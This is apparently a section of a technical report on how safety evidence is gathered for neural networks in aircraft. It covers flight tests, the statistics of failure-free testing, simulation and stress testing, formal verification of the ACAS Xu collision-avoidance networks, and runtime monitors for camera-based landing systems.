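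The most detailed recent results, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), are for software that alters a pilot's commands to keep the X-62A within set safety constraints. The software completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to violate the constraints. A human flew throughout, so the tests don't show how the software would interact with a network that pushes against a constraint in ways no pilot would. Software with a 5% chance of failing each test would also have a 49% chance of passing all 14, if the tests were independent.

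### What an accident report could reveal

Aircraft with conventional controllers have crashed when they behaved in ways the controllers were not designed for. Bosworth cites a B-1A bomber lost in 1984, when a change in wing sweep without the matching transfer of fuel altered its stability more than the control system could handle. In a presentation of their F-15 results, Burken and colleagues say that research on adaptive control declined after the crash of the X-15 rocket plane. Both cases show that a controller can reach its limits in conditions its designers did not consider, although neither was a failure of a learned component, because they predated neural networks in flight control.

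A clean accident record would be weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because very few aircraft carry them in regular service and they therefore have few chances to cause an accident. A failure may also be mistaken for something else. The oscillation on the F-15 was called "pilot-induced", and an investigator who had only the stick movements and the aircraft's motion could reasonably have blamed Pilot B. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could trace it to the network because they had a record of the weights. In a large network, even a complete record might not show which weights were responsible, and investigators would have to rerun the inputs through the same version of the software.

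If a safety pilot or an automatic check on an experimental flight disconnects the network in time, there is no accident to investigate. Developers would need to report these disconnections as well as crashes, because each one is useful evidence of what the network does in difficult conditions.

### From a few flights to ordinary service

The F-15 flights produced findings that the simulator could not have. In a summary of the project, Bosworth notes that the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the simulated loss of stability was milder than planned and the team had to prepare a larger one. There had been good reason to worry that real turbulence and sensor noise would harm the learning, but they did not. The only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

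Larson and colleagues later replayed a pilot's recorded stick movements in the simulator and found that the simulated aircraft moved very much as the real one had. This is a good test of the equations of motion but a poor one for pilot-induced oscillation, because a recording can't react to what the simulated aircraft does. Pilot B's reaction was part of the closed loop, so a different pilot in the simulator might not have produced the oscillation at all.

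Burken and colleagues report F-15 tests that were mostly flown straight and level at Mach 0.7 and 20,000 feet. The pilots knew that a failure was coming, and an engineer in the control room was monitoring the network's weights. Airline pilots would have no warning of a jammed control surface, and they might be flying at low altitude in cloud when it happened. Test teams can also postpone flights in bad weather. This is right for safety, but it keeps icing, heavy rain and strong gusts out of the data unless someone deliberately tests in them.

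A safety pilot who is ready to take over makes a flight test safer but limits what it can show. If the pilot takes over early, the test doesn't show whether the network would have recovered, and counting every takeover as a failure could make the network look worse than it is. If the pilot never takes over, the test shows that this version of the software stayed within what that pilot would tolerate on that day. Thousands of flight hours with a fixed version would provide more useful evidence, but showing that catastrophic failure conditions are rare enough would take far more hours than any flight-test programme could fly.

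## Statistical testing: what failure-free evidence can show

A long run without failures limits how often a system can plausibly fail. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The probability of a failure-free record, $e^{-\lambda n}$, falls to 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If the true failure rate $\lambda$ were higher than $3/n$, a failure-free record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

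To lower the bound to one in a billion per hour, $n$ must be three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would need 1,000 years. A single failure during that time raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and increases the required hours in proportion.

The rule also works for approaches and other separate trials if there are many of them. With only a few, testers find the bound by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for the failure probability $p$. Even if the Daedalean system had flown all 18 of its Florida approaches without failure, the bound would have been 15% per approach.

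### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

The one-in-a-billion target is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure during the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They were concerned that nobody could show that complex software had met it.

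In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the possible shortcuts, including extrapolating from the bugs already found. They fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed bugs. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10<sup>15</sup>. If the trend continued that far, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

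Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. Suppose each version runs once a second and is wrong with probability $p$ of one in a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more are wrong at once is about $3p^2$, or roughly one failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be from zero to about one per 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would have produced. Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but that would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

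Both papers were about handwritten software, but their arguments don't depend on how the program works internally, so they apply at least as strongly to neural networks. For example, three networks trained by different teams on the same images could all have learned to follow the same painted strip.

### What engineers already believe

The usual reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much that knowledge would have to contribute. They started with an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another $t$ hours is

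$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of running another million hours without failure is 0.1%.

They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be 50% confident, rather than 0.1%, after 1,000 failure-free hours. In one of their examples, the observer starts at 46%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief and the test adds about four percentage points.

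A good development record does not easily justify such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about its success rate, the probability of success on the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the method fails on the next one.

Evidence that software has no faults at all is more powerful. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that careful development should give a probability $P_0$ that the program is fault-free. If it does have faults, let $p$ be its chance of failing each time it is used. Then

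$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses}) = P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-p)^n$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first does not. If reviewers are 90% sure that a program is fault-free, they can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, however long it runs. This argument works well for a short program with a precise specification. It is much harder to make for a neural network that processes camera images, because nobody expects one to be right on every possible image. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) makes the same distinction between simple nuclear protection software, which might be fault-free, and self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

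They also found that more failure-free testing can eventually reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, but has some doubt that the tests are independent. A system that failed independently once in 100,000 uses would have about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests, so a perfect score on that many adds to the doubt about independence. Perhaps the tests were all easy in the same way, or the program that checks the answers missed failures. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, confidence rises at first and then falls.

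If the system might be fault-free, confidence levels off instead. For example, if an assessor gives a 70% probability to the system being fault-free and a 10% probability to failures tending to cluster, confidence never rises above about 87.5%. These are worst-case calculations, and an assessor with good evidence about the tests could reasonably be more confident. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

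Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. They reject the fixed limit that people sometimes cite the 1993 papers for. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all of them.

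### Asking less of the network

Engineers can also design the aircraft so that no single component has to meet the whole target. Suppose a network gives dangerous guidance once in 100,000 hours, and a separate check misses one dangerous output in 10,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous guidance gets through once in a billion hours. Testing both rates is expensive but possible. By the $3/n$ rule, the network must run for 300,000 hours without giving dangerous guidance, and the check must catch 30,000 dangerous outputs without missing any.

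As with the three voting programs, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If fog causes both the network and the check to fail, the combined failure rate could be close to the network's own rate. A hypothetical runway-alignment system in the FAA study from July 2026 has cameras on the nose and both wings. The three cameras should help when one lens is dirty, but a wet runway could affect all three images.

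Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear industry guideline that took this approach. Assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant's protection had to come from separate equipment.

### Changing the conditions or the network

The $3/n$ rule requires each condition to occur as often in testing as it will in service. Three thousand failure-free approaches in clear weather give a bound of one failure in 1,000 for clear weather and no bound for fog. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. The rule also requires testers to notice every failure, which is difficult when failures are silent.

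The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix after a failure could make the software worse by an unlimited amount, and they see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the new version for a long time. In handwritten software, an engineer can at least argue that a change to one function leaves the others alone. But retraining can change every weight in a network, and the taxiing network became less accurate after extra training on an intersection. Strictly, then, the count of failure-free hours, $n$, goes back to zero after any change, though the old record still provides some prior evidence about the new version.

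Repeated retraining also weakens failure-free evidence. Suppose developers require 30,000 approaches without a failure to show that a network fails less than once in 10,000 approaches. A network that fails at exactly that rate has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers retrain after every failed test but the network gets no better, the chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes is 51%. The version that passes will have a perfect record, so anyone judging that record also needs to know about the earlier attempts.

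### Three wrong images in a row

Independence matters even within a single approach. Suppose a network processes 600 images per approach and is wrong on 0.1% of them, and that the aircraft can tolerate one or two wrong images but not three in a row. If errors are independent, any given set of three consecutive images is all wrong with probability $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. There are 598 such sets in an approach, so the chance of three in a row is about

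$$598 \times 10^{-9} \approx 6\times 10^{-7}$$

This is less than one approach in a million. If the network instead misreads certain runways from start to finish, the same error rate of 0.1% per image means that one approach in 1,000 has 600 wrong images and the rest have none.

Errors can also come in bursts. In the Daedalean landing data, most errors stayed correlated for about 18 images. The third row of this table assumes bursts of that average length, with the same chance of a burst ending at each image.

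| How errors arrive | Approaches with three wrong in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Independently | 1 in 1.7 million |
| A whole approach at a time | 1 in 1,000 |
| In bursts averaging 18 images | 1 in 33 |

Bursts spread the same number of wrong images over more approaches than whole-approach errors do. Each burst is less dangerous, since it lasts a few seconds and the aircraft may have room to recover. Someone who knew only the error rate per image could not tell which row applied.

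Dependence between errors also reduces the evidence a test provides. Ten thousand error-free approaches contain six million images, and treating each image as a separate trial gives an upper bound of one error in two million images. If errors affect whole approaches, there are only 10,000 trials, and the bound is one in 3,300, which is 600 times weaker. If errors affect every approach to an airport, the number of trials is the number of airports.

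### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a network's true error rate is not much higher than its measured one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean studied these bounds in a joint project that ended in 2020. Balduzzi and colleagues later calculated bounds from the mean and variance of the landing system's errors and used them in a safety assessment of the system.

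A simple version starts with a single network, fixed before the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the error rate on $n$ independent images will be lower than the true rate by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. If the developers choose among $N$ networks using the same images, any of the $N$ could have been lucky, so the probability is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

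$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R$ is the true error rate and $\hat R$ the measured one. The table shows how much the square-root term adds when $\delta$ is 5%. The last row treats training as a choice among all possible settings of two million weights, each stored in 32 bits.

| What developers measure | $N$ | Images | Added to the measured error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
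| One finished network on test images | 1 | 2,000 | 2.7 points |
| The best of ten networks on the same test images | 10 | 2,000 | 3.6 points |
| The trained network on its own training images | $2^{64{,}000{,}000}$ | 14,433 | about 3,900 points |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the last bound is useless. Reducing the added error to one percentage point would take about 220 billion training images. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every setting of the weights, including those that training would never produce. More refined bounds are tighter, but they have an enormous gap to close.

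The bound in the first row is valid but weak for rare errors. For a network with no errors on 2,000 independent images, this formula bounds the error rate at 2.7%, while the $3/n$ rule bounds it at 0.15%. The second row shows how reusing a test set weakens the bound. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, warns that developers who evaluate several models on the test set must control this carefully or they may invalidate the guarantee.

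All three rows assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the measured ones. Cima and colleagues call inputs from the right distribution an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A bound on average error can also hide rare large errors. An average error of one pixel could mean an error of 1,000 pixels on one image in 1,000 and no error on the rest.

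### Making failures common in a simulator

Simulated flights are much cheaper than real ones. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion approaches takes three billion failure-free runs. If each approach lasts 100 seconds, 10,000 computers running at ten times real speed would finish in about 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but added that this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the program that checks each answer.

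Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and then correcting for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of condition $x$ in service and $q(x)$ is its density in the simulator, each failed run under condition $x$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure. Testers can use the same kind of weight to adapt old test images to a new mix of conditions, but a simulator can produce as many rare cases as they want.

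Suppose an approach fails only if a gust from the left exceeds 20 knots, and gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 knots. The limit is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is 2.9 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 350 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

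If the testers centre the simulated gusts on 20 knots instead of zero, half the runs fail, and a failure at exactly 20 knots counts as about four millionths of a failure. About 570 runs then give the same precision, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of more than 600,000. But the testers had to know that strong gusts were the danger. If the network also failed in calm air with a low sun, these 570 runs would almost certainly miss it, because hardly any of them would have calm air.

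Adaptive stress testing helps when nobody knows which conditions are dangerous. A learning program chooses disturbances one step at a time and scores higher if it causes a failure, and higher still if the disturbances were likely. Researchers have used it on prototypes of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, where the disturbances include the pilots' manoeuvres and a failure is a near mid-air collision. It can find combinations of ordinary events that testers might overlook. For example, if gusts are independent and normally distributed, four in a row of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one of four standard deviations followed by three moments of calm. If both sequences push the aircraft equally far off course, the first should score higher. The search finds a likely way to fail, but estimating the failure rate requires a further step, such as importance sampling.

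Both methods rely on a model of how likely each condition is. If the real gusts in the worked example had a standard deviation of 4.8 knots instead of 4, the failure probability would be 54 times as high, and the 570 simulated runs would not show it. A few hundred measured gusts would be enough to tell 4 knots from 4.8, but they would not help much in checking whether gusts above 20 knots are as rare as the normal distribution implies, because that sample would probably include none.

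## Mathematical proof: what verifying a network covers

Flight tests and simulations cover only the inputs that someone tried. But a network with frozen weights is a fixed formula, so software called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a range. Researchers have tried many verifiers on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, because its networks are small and take in a few numbers instead of an image.

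### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It has seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Its table holds a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of inputs, and the system gives the advisory with the best score.

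Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes. A single network trained to reproduce the scores took up 2.4 megabytes and gave a different advisory from the table at 2% of the points. It also took 50 times as long to run, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, each for one previous advisory and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, these networks had almost the same rate of near mid-air collisions as the table, about 1.5 in 10,000.

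*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the small networks with the tables. They agreed at 92% to 99% of the points where the right advisory was clear of conflict, but at only 57% to 70% of the points that called for a turn, a difference the average does not show. Some of this disagreement may be due to a difference in tables. Those in the comparison have nearly 90 million points for each of the five previous advisories, while Julian and colleagues describe 120 million in total. The networks are research networks based on an early version of ACAS Xu, not the operational system.

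### Splitting a network into cases

A property for a verifier consists of a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs, such as "if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500". The verifier searches for an input in the range that breaks the limit. It proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. Any such input it finds is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

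The search is hard because each ReLU unit can be on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the rest of the network is a weighted sum, and standard methods can find its highest value. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

An invented network with two units shows how this works. Its input $x$ is the distance to the intruder in tens of thousands of feet, between 4 and 6, and its output $s$ is the score for clear of conflict, where lower is better:

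$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,4.5-x), \qquad s = 1 + h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose that the property is $s \le 2.2$. Taken separately, $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ at most 0.5, so $s$ is at most 2.5. This doesn't prove the property, because it combines the highest value of $h_1$, at 60,000 feet, with the highest value of $h_2$, at 40,000 feet. Splitting the units into cases removes the problem:

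| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Possible values of $x$ | Score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | On | None | – | – |
| On | Off | 5 to 6 | $x-4$ | 2 |
| Off | On | 4 to 4.5 | $5.5-x$ | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | 4.5 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

The score never exceeds 2, so the property holds at every distance in the range. If the limit were 1.8, tests at 42,000, 47,000, 52,000 and 57,000 feet would all pass, but the verifier would find a counterexample in the second row, such as $x=5.9$, where the score is 1.9.

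### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the mismatch. Only after five repairs of the same unit does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

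The researchers checked ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total computing time for each.

| Situation | Property | Result | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| The same | Clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 |
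| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The advisory is strong right | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 |
| Large vertical separation | The advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | The advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | Violated by the 1 network tested | 11 |

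Katz, Barrett and colleagues decided that the 35 violations in the second row were acceptable and that the fault was in the property, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed. The researchers planned to retrain that network and would then have to repeat any earlier proofs about it.

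Some of the properties are also weaker than they sound. The property in the third row guarantees that the networks will always advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, but not that the turn will be in a useful direction.

### Verifiers in 2026

Newer verifiers put much more effort into finding good bounds before they split anything. If a unit's input lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output is never above the straight line that rises from 0 at $l$ to $u$ at $u$. In the invented network, the lines are $(x-4)/2$ for $h_1$ and $(6-x)/4$ for $h_2$. Adding them up gives

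$$s \;\le\; 1 + \frac{x-4}{2} + \frac{6-x}{4} \;=\; 0.5 + \frac{x}{4} \;\le\; 2$$

This proves the limit of 2.2 without splitting either unit. Unlike the separate limits on $h_1$ and $h_2$, the lines reflect that both units depend on the same $x$.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, computes such lines on graphics processors and splits only the cases they don't settle. The competition's test problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with VGG-16 (an image classifier with more than 100 million weights) and vision transformers (a newer type of image network). The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours, less than Reluplex took on some single properties.

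A verifier that can handle a large image network on one problem may fail on another problem for the same network. A typical problem for an image classifier covers one image and only tiny changes to its pixels, so many of the network's units stay on or stay off under all of those changes. Proving something about a wide range of images is much harder.

### Errors from computer arithmetic

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, if you start with 100 million, add 1 and then subtract 100 million, you get 0, but if you subtract before adding, you get 1. A network's output can therefore depend slightly on the order in which a processor adds terms. Rounding inside the verifier could produce a false proof, and a proof that is correct for exact arithmetic might not quite apply to the numbers the aircraft's computer calculates.

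Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not guarantee a correct result.

The competition had a related problem. In earlier years, its organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a property's constraints, so one verifier could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly inside the stated range, and they ran the network themselves in a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earned points but could no longer invalidate another verifier's proof. The organisers note that some borderline cases will still depend on the details of the software.

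Engineers can deal with much of this by leaving a margin. If they know that rounding changes a score by less than 0.01, a proof that the score stays below 1,499 is enough to show that it stays below 1,500 with rounding. A margin doesn't help when two advisories have almost equal scores, because a tiny error can change which one the system gives.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move, so proving a property of a single advisory does not show that they will. Julian and Kochenderfer extended the proof to whole encounters in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They divided the possible encounters into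 small cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The system is safe if no chain of cells leads to a near mid-air collision.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) examined two collision avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend, and proved both safe within limits on how the aircraft could move. For the turning system, the proof assumed that the two aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and that the intruder turned at no more than 1 degree per second. The method can also allow for sensor error and for pilots who react late. But when the pilot could be up to three seconds late, it could no longer guarantee that the climbing and descending system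 was safe. A pilot told to descend might climb for a few seconds first and end up above the intruder. The system would then tell the pilot to climb, just as the pilot began to descend.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their whole range of speeds. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation) and worked backwards to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

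The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same encounters led to collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one of them, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Since the sensors and the pilot were perfect, the advisories caused the collisions. The analysis did not cover the original table, so it doesn't show whether the compression introduced the faulty advisories or the networks learned them from the table.

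Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that no collision was possible. This proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs the way the proof assumes. Engineers could build that rounding into the aircraft, usually with a small loss of performance.

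In encounters where the aircraft were also losing vertical separation, 150 million random simulations produced only about seven collisions, all with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. Bak and Tran's proof method, which works backwards, found one at 964 feet per second. Rare-event simulation might have done better than random sampling, but it could not have proved that the faster speeds were safe.

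### Keeping part of the table

If a network disagrees with the table for some inputs, engineers can keep the table for those inputs. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid of this kind. Engineers divide the inputs into small regions and try to prove, for each region, that the network's advisory agrees with the table's. The aircraft uses the network where the proof succeeds and the stored part of the table everywhere else. Pagetti (2023) calls this stored part a safety net.

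This is a good use of a verifier, because a failed or unfinished proof takes up some memory but doesn't make the system less safe. Enough of these proofs can use up the available memory, though. If the full table takes 2 gigabytes and the avionics have room for 120 megabytes, the safety net can hold at most 6% of the table. Boniol and colleagues note that storing fragments reduces the memory saving and makes the system more complex.

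Their alternative replaces the network with a decision diagram of the table, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that stores repeated parts only once. The diagram reproduces every advisory exactly, so there is no approximation to verify. It omits the scores behind the advisories, which ACAS Xu can use to combine advice about several intruders. The method also needs a complete table to compress, and no such table exists for camera images.

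### Why images are harder

It is easy to write a formula for every distance from 40,000 to 60,000 feet, but not for every image of a runway seen from three metres left of the centreline. Even the small taxiing network's images have 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 brightness values. With 256 levels of grey, there are about $10^{308}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like random noise. A property that had to hold for all of them would be false for any useful network, and no formula picks out the ones that show a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of real-world images mathematically.

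One way around this is to start from a real image and prove that the output hardly changes if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. The proof covers faint noise but not a tyre mark or a painted strip, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

In their 2021 taxiing study, Katz, Corso and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a generator, to draw the runway image for a given position and heading. Its two other inputs account for variation in the scene, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then fed the generator's images directly into the taxiing network. The combined network has only four inputs, each with a simple range, so existing verifiers can handle it.

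The generator learned from 10,000 X-Plane images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands possible in each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error would stay on it. From any starting heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it would settle near the centreline within 16 seconds. Unlike the reachability map described earlier, which used the simulator's own images only at grid points, this proof also covers the positions and headings between those points, but it uses generated images.

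The result was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards. The aircraft may really leave the runway from there, but the method also overestimates the danger. At each step, if the aircraft might touch a cell, the method assumes it could be anywhere in that cell. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this overestimate by analysing two steps at once. In one taxiing example, this proved safety where analysing one step at a time had failed.

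### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out how well these match the simulator's images, Katz, Corso and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. For the generator they chose, most distances were small, but exact matches were unlikely. Strictly speaking, the proof may therefore not cover even the training images.

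Another generator they tried produced only views from between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have been just as valid but would not have covered important parts of the runway. Their chosen generator often produced odd shapes when its two extra inputs were near their limits, so they cut the range of each from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations. They report that the cut had little effect on how well the generator matched the training images. However, they made it after seeing the first verification results, so anyone relying on the proof would want to check what the cut excluded.

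The study left other weather, other times of day and pixel noise to future work. It also does not cover features missing from those 200 metres, such as a crossing runway.

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested, but it cannot show that the set matches the world. For ACAS Xu, a few comparisons in flight are enough to check that the measured distance, angles and speeds lie within the ranges the proof covers, but they don't test whether the sensors are right or whether the intruder will keep flying straight. For a camera image, even checking that the input belongs to the set is difficult, because the set consists of whatever images the generator can produce.

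## Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

When engineers can't prove in advance that every camera image will belong to a tested set, they can still use a monitor to check each image as it arrives. A monitor is a component that checks a network's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation. It can reject an output so that the rest of the aircraft doesn't use it, which in effect adds the fault signal that the network lacks.

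A monitor can check whether conditions are inside the ODD, whether the input resembles the training data, or whether this particular network is likely to be wrong on that input. Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind and tested all three on their runway detector.

### One algorithm for each question

The check on the operational design domain (ODD) was a list of range limits. Besides the limits on distance and descent path, the aircraft has to be within 4 degrees of the approach path sideways, with roll and yaw of no more than 10 degrees and the nose between level and 8 degrees down. On a real aircraft, satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply these values. Engineers can verify such rules by conventional means, which is a big advantage. But the rules covered only part of the ODD, because the images came from the LARD dataset, which doesn't record the weather. Range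 checks also need a position from another source, even though the camera system is meant to measure position. A rough position is usually accurate enough, except near the limits.

To check whether an image resembles the training data, Dario and colleagues measured its brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They fitted a smooth curve to each measurement's distribution over the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four measurements falls outside its range. This can also catch faulty equipment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras and worn sensor mounts among the causes of distribution shift. However, the monitor would probably miss a painted strip at the side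 of the runway, because the strip would hardly change any of the four measurements.

The monitor for likely errors checks values inside the network, just before its output. Dario and colleagues recorded these values for every correct detection on the training images and sorted them into clusters. The lowest and highest values in each position define a box around each cluster. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if its internal values fall inside one of the boxes.

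Suppose there were only two internal values, and correct detections gave the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6), (7, 1) and (8, 2). A single box around all four would also contain (5, 4), which is not close to any of them. Two boxes, one around the first two points and one around the last two, exclude it. More clusters give tighter boxes, but they also reject more correct detections that differ slightly from the recorded ones.

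A box monitor catches slightly more errors when its boxes are built without the training images that the network misclassifies. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. The internal values for these images were often outliers that stretched the boxes. Removing the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

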